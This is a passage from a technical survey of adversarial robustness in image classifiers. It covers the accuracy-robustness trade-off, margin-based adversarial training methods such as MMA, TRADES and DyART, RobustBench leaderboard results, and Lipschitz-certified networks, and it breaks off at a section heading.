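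Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, with $\eta$ around $3/\sqrt d$. Each of these further features barely predicts the label alone, but the sign of their average matches $y$ more than 99% of the time.

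For $d=3{,}072$, $\eta$ is 0.054. The classifier that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate, and a typical input is at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.054 from its decision boundary. The classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate, and every input is at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The second classifier has larger distances but makes about forty times as many errors.

No cleverer classifier escapes. An attacker who can move each feature by $2\eta$ can give the weak features of class $+1$ the distribution they have in class $-1$. An attacked input of class $+1$ whose first feature is right then looks exactly like a normal input of class $-1$ whose first feature is wrong. Such normal inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least 80% of them right. It must then get at least 80% of the matching attacked inputs wrong. In general, a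 classifier with clean error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

which is 19% for a clean error of 1%. The limit holds even with unlimited training data.

Stutz and colleagues reply, correctly, that the attacker changes the true class. After the attack, the weak features of a typical input favor the other class by odds of about 66 million to one, while the first feature favors the original class by only 19 to one, so the classifier's new answer is the sensible one. Tsipras and colleagues have a second argument that this reply does not refute. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for some dataset, networks may still get their accuracy from fragile features, and robust training would then take those features away.

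### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) provide evidence on whether real images resemble this construction. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured the smallest $L_\infty$ distance between any two images of different classes in four datasets, leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

| Data | Closest pair within training set | Closest test–training pair | Usual attack size |
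|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is accurate and robust up to $r$, because a change of size $r$ leaves the input within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, or 27 brightness steps, more than three times the usual attack size of 8 steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, and note that the classes in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way.

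The measurement refutes the idea that the classes in these datasets are too close together for a robust classifier to exist, but separation is a weak condition. If 50,000 CIFAR-10-sized images of random noise were given random labels, the closest pair would still be about 0.9 apart, although there would be nothing to learn. Separation guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images at hand. Whether a network can find one that also works on new images is a harder problem, and Yang and colleagues concede that their result doesn't settle it for the whole distribution.

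They attribute the drop in accuracy from robust training to poor generalization. On CIFAR-10, robust training methods lowered test accuracy by eight to ten points while still fitting at least 98.9% of the training images. On handwritten digits, the larger of their two networks lost no test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

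If this is right, more data should also help. In Stutz and colleagues' experiment on letters, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as many images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on digits, and lowered it when there were many. The two findings are compatible because ordinary training also improves with more data and can stay ahead at equal sample sizes.

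### Flexible classifiers and the best boundary

Limited model flexibility is another possible cause of the conflict. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Javanmard and colleagues precisely characterized the trade-off in 2020 for linear models, in which adversarial training improves robustness but lowers accuracy. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied the opposite extreme, a two-class classifier that can divide the input space in any way. They compared the classifier that has the lowest robust error at radius $\epsilon$ to the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its more probable class and so has the lowest possible clean error.

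They proved that, within any bounded region, the robust boundary and the Bayes boundary are at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ apart, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The best earlier bound was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is 0.999 for CIFAR-10 images and $\epsilon=0.031$, too large to be informative. The new exponents don't depend on the input dimension $d$, and for small attacks the robust boundary need not be far from the Bayes boundary.

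The theorem assumes that the probability densities of the two classes are continuous and cross at a clear angle. The data of Tsipras and colleagues don't meet these assumptions, because their first feature takes only two values. The constant also typically grows with the dimension, in proportion to $d$ in the smooth case. With finite data, Morris and colleagues need more than $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, a number with about 7,000 digits for CIFAR-10 images. Their result therefore attributes the conflict to limited data and limited classifiers but doesn't offer a way around either. The conflict persists in practice, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle.

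## Adversarial training that enlarges the distance

Ordinary training changes the distance to the decision boundary only as a side effect. Researchers designed adversarial training to keep the boundary away from the training images, although its simplest version doesn't measure the distance. Later methods estimate the distance for each image and use it directly in training, with mixed results.

### Training at a fixed radius

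Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017. It uses the same radius $\epsilon$ for every image and minimizes the worst loss within that radius, averaged over the training set:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x_i+\delta,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy loss. At each update, a PGD attack of about ten steps changes every image in the batch to raise its loss. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, treating those images as fixed.

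If the worst loss within $\epsilon$ of the image is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the network's confidence in the correct class is above one half everywhere in that range. The network then classifies every input there correctly, so the distance to the boundary exceeds $\epsilon$. But comparing a worst loss of 0.1 with one of 0.5 doesn't show how much further away the boundary is in the first case. PGD can also miss the worst input, so in practice even the conclusion that the distance exceeds $\epsilon$ is only an estimate.

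*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows that the effect of a successful update on a single image's distance to the decision boundary depends on whether the boundary was inside the radius, on it or outside it. An update is successful if it raises the worst logit margin within the radius.

Suppose the logit margin is 2 at the image and falls by 1 for every unit the image moves in some direction, so the boundary is 2 away. The lowest margin within a training radius of 4 is then $-2$. A training update could lower the margin at the image to 1 and make it fall to $-1$ over the first two units, then stay at $-1$. The lowest margin has risen from $-2$ to $-1$, but the boundary is now only 1 away. So when the training radius is larger than the distance to the boundary, lowering the adversarial loss can bring the boundary closer.

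With a training radius of 1, the smallest margin within the radius is 1. An update could raise the margin to 1.5 throughout the radius and make it drop to zero at a distance of 1.2. The distance to the boundary shrinks here too, from 2 to 1.2, but the boundary can't come inside the radius. Ding and colleagues describe training with a radius smaller than the distance as maximizing a lower bound on the distance. The bound is the distance to the nearest point where the margin equals its previous minimum, and here it rises from 1 to about 1.07. A successful update is certain to increase the distance only if the radius equals the distance.

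This analysis predicts that large radii will cause problems early in training, when most images are close to the boundary. When Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at a fixed $L_\infty$ radius of 24/255, it reached about 10% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, the same as guessing one class for every image. When they increased the radius linearly from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% accuracy on clean images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255.

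### Moving the boundary away from an image

If the best radius for an image is its own distance to the decision boundary, training could use that distance directly. However, it is hard to compute how the distance changes with the weights, because the distance is the result of a search and the weights determine which inputs count as boundary points.

Ding and colleagues got around this by proving that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the distance with respect to the weights is a positive multiple of the gradient of the logit margin at the nearest boundary point. A suitable weight update that raises the logit margin at that point therefore moves the boundary away from the image. They also proved a weaker version for ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous.

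The one-unit network from earlier sections shows why the location matters. Its score gap is $x-11\max(0,x-b)$ with the bend at $b=10$, and the boundary point nearest the input $x=8$ is $x=11$. If training can change only $b$, raising $b$ by 0.1 raises the gap at $x=11$ from 0 to 1.1. The slope there is $-10$, so the boundary moves out by 0.11, to 11.11.

At $x=8$, changing $b$ does not affect the gap, so ordinary training on this input would leave the bend where it is. Adversarial training with a radius of 1 would also leave it there, because the worst input between 7 and 9 is 7. A radius of 2.5 is enough to move it, because the worst input is then 10.5, which lies beyond the bend.

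### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues built max-margin adversarial (MMA) training on this result. Its objective adds up how far each correctly classified image falls short of a target distance $d_{\max}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d(x_i)\}\ +\ c\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\ell(x_j,y_j)$$

An image already further than $d_{\max}$ from the boundary adds nothing to the loss, so a few very distant images can't dominate it. Misclassified images contribute an ordinary classification loss, weighted by a constant $c$, because the network must classify them correctly before their distance can grow.

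The working algorithm replaces this objective with one that is easier to optimize. The gradient of the logit margin jumps whenever a different rival class takes second place, which made training unstable. Ding and colleagues therefore use a soft version that combines all the rival logits:

$$m_{\text{soft}}(x)=z_y(x)-\ln\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j(x)}$$

The soft margin $m_{\text{soft}}$ is never larger than the true logit margin, and with ten classes it is smaller by at most $\ln 9$, about 2.2. The soft boundary, where $m_{\text{soft}}=0$, is therefore at least as close to the image as the true boundary, so pushing it outwards raises a lower bound on the distance to the true boundary.

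For each correctly classified image, the algorithm runs PGD at the radius it stored for that image in the previous epoch. It then searches back and forth along the direction PGD found for the soft boundary, and stores the distance from the image to that boundary point as the new radius. If the distance is below $d_{\max}$, the algorithm adds the boundary point to the batch. The network trains on these points with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient has the same direction as that of the soft margin.

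Training only on boundary points made the loss very flat around the images, which weakened the PGD attack that the method depends on. To counter this, Ding and colleagues gave the clean images a third of the weight in the loss and the boundary points two thirds.

They compared MMA with fixed-radius training on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network 320 times per image, using ten PGD runs on the network itself and ten transferred from each of the 31 other networks in the comparison. The last column of the table gives the area under each network's curve of robust accuracy against radius, calculated from their results at eight radii up to 32/255. As in Cinà and colleagues' comparison of attacks, this area equals the average distance, here measured in brightness steps and capped at 32.

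| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| Fixed radius, 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 8.8 |
| Fixed radius, 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 3.2 |
| Radius growing to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 8.3 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}=12/255$ | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 7.9 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}=20/255$ | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 8.6 |
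| MMA, $d_{\max}=32/255$ | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 8.9 |

MMA's main advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen setting. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by four points, while raising the fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by sixteen. Almost no image reached the 32/255 target, but the network still had about the same average distance as the one trained at a fixed radius of 16/255, and much higher clean accuracy.

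Ding and colleagues also tracked the distances of 500 training images during $L_2$ training, estimating them with a 1,000-step attack. Nearly all the distances started close to zero. After fixed-radius training at 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with $d_{\max}=3$. Fixed-radius training did, however, push some images more than 2.5 from the boundary. These results fit the analysis of images whose distance is below the training radius, but 2.5 is a large radius, five times the $L_2$ radius that CIFAR-10 benchmarks normally use.

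### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019. It separates the loss into a term for accuracy on clean images and a term for stability around them:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy. The second term is small when the probabilities hardly change within the radius, so minimizing it keeps the boundary away from a correctly classified image. The term doesn't use the label, so for a misclassified image it stabilizes the wrong answer, and only the first term pushes the network to correct it.

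Ding and colleagues tested a TRADES network published by its creators. It had 84.9% clean accuracy, 52.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 18.2% at 16/255. Its average distance, calculated as in the table, was 9.3 brightness steps, compared with 8.9 for the best MMA network. TRADES therefore did slightly better on the quantity that MMA training targets, though part of the difference may be because the TRADES network was much larger.

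### Results under stronger attacks

The PGD attacks of 2018 were weaker than the ones researchers use now. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if another attack fools it more often. For the MMA network with 84.36% clean accuracy, it lists 41.44% robust accuracy at 8/255, nearly six points below the 47.18% that Ding and colleagues reported.

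The TRADES network's accuracy did not fall. It is 53.08% on the leaderboard, at a very slightly smaller radius of 0.031, so the gap between the two methods grew from about six points to nearly twelve. One possible cause is the flat loss around the images, which Ding and colleagues had already noticed. The clean-image term reduced this flatness, but enough may have remained to make PGD miss some nearby boundary points.

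Xu and colleagues retrained the main methods on the same 28-layer architecture, stopping early to limit robust overfitting and averaging the weights over time. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, MMA reached 44.02% accuracy, fixed-radius adversarial training 53.20% and TRADES 54.28%. TRADES led the fixed-radius method by only about one point, compared with nine on RobustBench, where Madry and colleagues' original network has 44.04%. Much of the progress after 2017 evidently came from better ways of running the same training, since the newer network was no deeper than the original.

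### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues also studied how a single update of adversarial training changes the distances between the training images and the decision boundary. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which that distance grows during training, so a positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

Let $\hat x$ be the nearest boundary point to an image $x$, where the logit margin $m$ is zero. When the weights change at a rate $\theta'$, the margin at $\hat x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)\cdot\theta'$. If it rises, $\hat x$ is no longer on the boundary, and the nearest boundary point has to be further out, where the margin has fallen back to zero. The margin falls by at most $\|\nabla_x m(\hat x)\|_q$ per unit of distance, where $q$ denotes the dual norm. Dividing the two rates gives the speed:

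$$s(x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x)\|_q}$$

In the one-unit example, raising $b$ at a rate of 1 gives a numerator of 11 and a denominator of 10, so the boundary moves away from $x=8$ at a speed of 1.1. The formula holds for all the usual norms, including $L_\infty$, as long as the margin is differentiable near $\hat x$. If $\hat x$ is only the closest boundary point in its neighborhood, the formula gives the speed of that part of the boundary.

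The numerator shows how training on an image can shorten its distance to the boundary. Gradient descent updates the weights using the average loss over a batch, so the change in one image's distance also depends on the other images. Suppose a classifier labels inputs above a threshold of 0 as positive, and its training points are two positive ones at 1 and a negative one at $-1$, all equally far from the threshold. The two positive points outweigh the negative one in the average, so the update lowers the threshold, moving it closer to the negative point.

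Xu and colleagues measured how adversarial training moves the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, using two partially trained ResNet-18 networks. One had ordinary training and no robust accuracy. The other had adversarial training, with 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. They ran one update of adversarial training at 8/255 on each network and calculated the boundary's speed for every correctly classified image in the batch, using the FAB attack to find the boundary points. Among images less than 8/255 from the boundary, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

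Adversarial training needs to protect these images. But the boundary moved away from about 70% of them, and the measurement covers one update on one batch for each network. An image that loses distance in one update can gain it back in others, so the figures show that the process is inefficient but not which images end up worse off.

### Dynamics-aware robust training

To make such conflicts favour the closest images, Xu and colleagues developed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, or DyART. It assigns each correctly classified image a cost that depends on its distance $R$:

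$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\frac1\alpha e^{-\alpha R}, & R<r_0\\ 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty on an image falls as its distance to the boundary grows, and it falls fastest at the smallest distances. When an update moves the boundary away from one image and toward another, the total penalty therefore falls more if the first image is the one nearer the boundary. The full loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus $\lambda$ times the average penalty.

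The weight gradient of this cost follows from the speed formula:

$$\nabla_\theta h(R)=\frac{h'(R)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x)\|_q}\,\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)$$

MMA training treats the denominator as a constant. It also gives every boundary point about the same weight, because cross-entropy equals $\ln 2$ everywhere on the soft boundary. An image one brightness step from the boundary therefore counts no more than one ten steps away. DyART keeps the denominator, which gives less weight to images where the network is steep at the boundary, since raising the margin there moves the boundary only a little.

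The exponential favors images near the boundary less strongly than its description suggests. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used $\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$, so the slope of the cost is 1 at a distance of zero and 0.83 just below the threshold. The cutoff at $r_0$ has a stronger effect, because images beyond it don't count at all. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they used $\alpha=5$ and $r_0=32/255$, which lowers the slope just below the threshold to 0.53.

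Xu and colleagues tested each method at several radii with AutoAttack, using the same 28-layer CIFAR-10 network design.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

In robust accuracy, DyART leads TRADES by 0.4 points at 8/255 but trails it by 0.8 at 16/255. DyART's advantage is clearer in clean accuracy, where it leads by 2.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18, DyART had the highest clean accuracy, 49.71%, and the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, 18.02%, compared with 16.46% for the fixed-radius method.

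DyART also reduced the conflicts. Most images were within 4/255 of the ordinarily trained ResNet-18's boundary. One DyART update moved the boundary towards 15.3% of these images, while one update of fixed-radius training on the same batch moved it towards 29.2%. Halving the conflicts raised robust accuracy by only 1.5 points over fixed-radius training, so conflicts probably account for only a small part of the robustness that adversarial training fails to reach.

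### The cost of finding the boundary

Fixed-radius adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each image needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weight update. Measuring distances adds more computation. FAB needs the gradient for every rival class at each step, so twenty steps take about 200 gradient calculations per image with ten classes and 20,000 with a thousand.

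Xu and colleagues avoid the dependence on the number of classes with a soft boundary like the one in MMA training. They add a parameter that controls how closely it follows the real boundary. At their setting, the soft and real logit margins differ by at most 0.44 with ten classes. The adapted FAB attack then needs one gradient per step, as PGD does. However, DyART uses twenty steps, while fixed-radius training often uses ten. DyART also needs about ten epochs of ordinary training first, because the distance is defined only for images the network already classifies correctly.

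### Minimum or average distance

Methods that train on distances have to combine the distances of many images into one number. For linear classifiers, the weight-space margin problem maximizes the minimum distance, which is that of the training image closest to the decision boundary. MMA and DyART instead use averages, with a limit on how much any one image can contribute.

The two targets can favour different boundaries. For a linear classifier with two equally large classes, *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) shows that maximizing the average distance, with distances for misclassified points counted as negative, makes the weight vector point from one class mean to the other. In the paper's example, one class is spread along a thin vertical strip at $x=-1$, from $y=-4$ to $y=2$, and the other along a strip at $x=1$, from $y=-2$ to $y=4$. The class means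 are $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the boundary that maximizes the average distance is diagonal. Its average distance is 1.41, but it misclassifies a sixth of the points. A vertical boundary halfway between the strips makes no errors, but its average distance is only 1.

In their 2019 workshop paper *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu argue that the average distance to the decision boundary is a better indicator of robustness than the minimum. They trained logistic regression to separate handwritten 0s from 1s, which it does with no training errors. The minimum distance rose throughout training towards the largest value a linear classifier can reach, while the average fell sharply in the first few epochs and then kept falling. They saw the same pattern in networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and conclude that ordinary training trades a smaller average distance for a larger minimum.

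The linear experiment is solid because its distances have an exact formula. For the networks, Wu and Yu estimated each distance from the largest gradient among about 51,000 random points near the image. Like CLEVER, this method can miss steep regions. Some of their robust accuracies also look too high. Their ordinary convolutional network on MNIST kept 87.5% accuracy under PGD at an $L_2$ radius of 2, whereas Pintor and colleagues used several attacks and found a median distance of 1.41 for an ordinary network on the same data. The networks differ, but the attack probably missed many nearby boundary points.

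Wu and Yu then trained networks with a penalty that increases the average distance between inner features and the boundary, and a second penalty that limits how much the earlier layers can magnify a change. On CIFAR-10, the estimated average input distance of a convolutional network rose from 0.09 to 0.31, while its clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 78.1%. The second penalty alone raised the average distance to 0.26, so it accounted for most of the gain.

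Neither the average nor the minimum distance to the boundary alone determines robust accuracy at a given radius. If every image is 6/255 from the boundary, the average and the minimum are both 6/255, and robust accuracy is 100% at a radius of 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. If half the images are 12/255 away and the rest are 1/255 away, the average is 6.5/255, the minimum is 1/255, and robust accuracy is 50% at both radii. When the attack size is unknown, a reasonable target is the average of distances capped at a limit, as in MMA, because it equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius up to that limit.

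Yan and colleagues mainly wanted to improve clean accuracy, and they argue that the smallest distances to the decision boundary matter most for this. Their method, adversarial margin maximization, measures distances with DeepFool and trains the network to increase them, differentiating through all the attack's steps. In each batch, it uses only correctly classified images that are the closest to the boundary in their class and among the closest fifth overall.

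On MNIST, a small network's test error was 1.79% with ordinary training. It was 2.26% when the regularizer averaged the plain distances of all images, and 0.94% when the average used an exponential that emphasized short distances. Applying the exponential to only the closest images gave 0.90%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from emphasizing close images, either through the exponential or by selecting them.

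The average DeepFool distance on test images also rose, from 0.76 to 1.90 for the same small network. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.15 to 0.29 while the error fell from 6.25% to 5.85%. These gains are hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues measured the distance with the same attack that the networks were trained to resist. The measured distance could have risen because the boundary was further away or because DeepFool had more trouble finding it.

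### Simple and complex methods compared

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues proposed an alternative that requires less computation and no attack. Their loss penalizes every image whose first-order distance estimate is below a target. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared this loss with DyART by adding parts of DyART to it. The comparison used VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10.

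The table gives results at 8/255 for the version of each method that did best against APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that runs self-adjusting PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first and DyART's cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
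| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that a period of ordinary training and a loss that emphasizes short distances both help greatly, while more accurate distances don't necessarily help. The AutoAttack results don't support the first two claims. Under AutoAttack, none of the simple variants was meaningfully robust, including the one that seemed to withstand APGD-CE on half of the images. Choosing versions by their score against a single attack also favours networks that happen to defeat that attack.

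A likely explanation is the way the first-order loss computes its gradients. The denominator of its distance estimate is the norm of the score gap's gradient. Differentiating that norm with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Elsayed and colleagues treat it as a constant. Each update then raises the logit margin, with a different weight for each image. Scaling up the logits raises the margin without moving the boundary, and it also shrinks the cross-entropy gradient that APGD-CE follows. This would produce the pattern in the table, but Brooks and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

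They attribute DyART's success to using the correct gradient of the distance with respect to the weights. This is plausible, but they inferred it by elimination, because no variant combined the simpler gradient with all of DyART's other parts. DyART was also sensitive to its training settings. The version with the best clean accuracy, 84.89%, had an accuracy of 18.77% against APGD-CE and 0.01% against AutoAttack.

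### The best robust accuracies in 2026

Data and network size contribute more than new training objectives to the robustness of the top networks on RobustBench. The entries below are from the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, as of April 2026. Most top networks are WideResNets, whose names give the number of layers and a width multiplier. The synthetic images come from generative models that other researchers trained to imitate real photographs.

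| Network | Year | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-28-10, DyART | 2023 | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
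| WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 2024 | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading network on 6,000 times as many synthetic images as CIFAR-10 has real ones. The rows for WideResNet-28-10, which all use the same design, show that the quality of the images matters as well as their number. Twenty million images from a better generative model gave a robust accuracy four points higher than a hundred million from an earlier one. DyART reached 63.89%, well below the best result for the same design, but it used half as many images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

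The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, shows how uncertain the top scores are. It takes the leading network after training and adds an operation that removes small variations in its inner features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the added operation reduced this to 73.10%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues anticipated such cases when they introduced the benchmark in *RobustBench* and invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

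The leading entry is now two years old. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust networks on the same list, all from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks Bartoldson's network first on CIFAR-10, and ranks the 70-layer network that Wang and colleagues trained on synthetic images first on CIFAR-100. Researchers may have published better results without submitting them to the leaderboard.

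By this list's figures, adversarial training no longer lowers clean accuracy much. The leading network reaches 93.68%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench uses for reference, which has 0% robust accuracy. This comparison favors the robust network, which is far larger and was trained on vastly more data. *VanillaBench* instead compares each robust network with an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

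The room for improvement in robust accuracy is smaller than the gap to 100%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with network size and data but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. In those cases, if the decision boundary were more than 8 brightness steps from the original image, the network would keep the original label even after the picture had come to look like something else.

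## Networks whose output margin guarantees a distance

In an ordinary network, computable upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are so large that a logit margin guarantees almost no distance to the decision boundary. Researchers have therefore built networks with a small, known bound $L$. In these networks, each unit of logit margin adds $1/(\sqrt2 L)$ to the certified distance, within which no change to the input can alter the decision.

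*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a logit margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within an $L_2$ distance of about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its logit margin is only 0.34, but this guarantees that the decision boundary is at least about 0.24 away, more than three times as far as the ResNet's.

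### Lipschitz-margin training

A large certificate requires a large ratio of logit margin to $L$. A small $L$ alone isn't enough, because a network that gives every class the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero but can't classify anything. Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018, puts this ratio into the loss. Before the softmax, it adds $\sqrt2\,c\,L$ to every logit except the correct one, where $c$ is a distance the designer chooses. The training loss is then low only if the logit margin is larger than $\sqrt2\,c\,L$, which makes the certificate larger than $c$.

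If an image has a logit margin of 3 and the network has Lipschitz constant $L=2$, the certified distance is $3/(2\sqrt2)=1.06$. With $c=0.5$ the method adds 1.41 to the wrong logits, which leaves a margin of 1.59. With $c=1.5$ it adds 4.24, which exceeds the margin by 1.24, so the image counts as misclassified in the loss. Doubling all the logits would not help, because $L$ would double too and the shortfall would grow to 2.49.

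Tsuzuku and colleagues compute $L$ by multiplying the layer bounds, except where the network adds the outputs of two branches, where they add the branches' bounds. They estimate each weight matrix's spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. The weights change little between updates, so one iteration per update is enough during training, and it takes about as much computation as one more image in the batch. They also include the rescaling from batch normalization in $L$, because it can otherwise undo any limit on the weights.

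On handwritten digits, the median certificate rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02 with the new training. This is larger than the median adversarial change that an attack found for the ordinary network, which was 0.97. The new training also tightened the bound, reducing the product of layer bounds from about 40 times the estimated true constant to 1.42 times. Together with the other sources of looseness, this left a median factor of 1.72 between the new network's certificate and the shortest successful attack.

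The results were weaker on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The clean accuracy of a 16-layer WideResNet fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, while its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack at an $L_2$ size of 0.5 rose from 21% to 55%. Its median certificate was only 0.029. Raising the median above 0.08 required a different architecture and lowered clean accuracy to 86%.

### An extra class for unproven answers

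Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, moved the certificate into the network's output. Their GloRo networks have an additional class, written $\bot$, which stands for "not certified at radius $\epsilon$". If $j$ is the class with the highest logit and $K_i$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit $i$, the logit of the extra class is

$$z_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\bigl(z_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon\bigr)$$

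The extra logit is the highest score any rival class would reach if its logit rose as fast as its bound allows over a distance $\epsilon$, plus the most the leading logit could drop over that distance. If the leading logit is 6, the rival logit is 3 and both bounds are 4, the extra logit at $\epsilon=0.14$ is 4.1, so the network predicts class $j$ with a certificate. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the extra logit is 7, so the network abstains. The switch happens at the guaranteed distance, $(6-3)/(4+4)=0.375$.

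No training image has the label $\bot$, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including $\bot$, penalizes the network when an image is misclassified or too close to the boundary. The bounds $K_i$ are fixed after training, so certifying an image takes one pass through the network. Leino and colleagues certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds. A competing method that computes a local bound for every image took 5.8 seconds, and one that bounds the set of reachable outputs took 42 minutes.

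Leino and colleagues proved that using one global Lipschitz constant need not certify fewer points than using local constants, even though only the slope near the image matters. If a classifier's local constants certify every point in a finite set at radius $\epsilon$, then points of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A new score can then be defined for each input as its distance to the nearest border between differently labelled points. That score has slope 1 everywhere, and its global constant certifies all the same points. The theorem shows only that such a function exists, and training may not find it.

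### Layers that do not stretch their input

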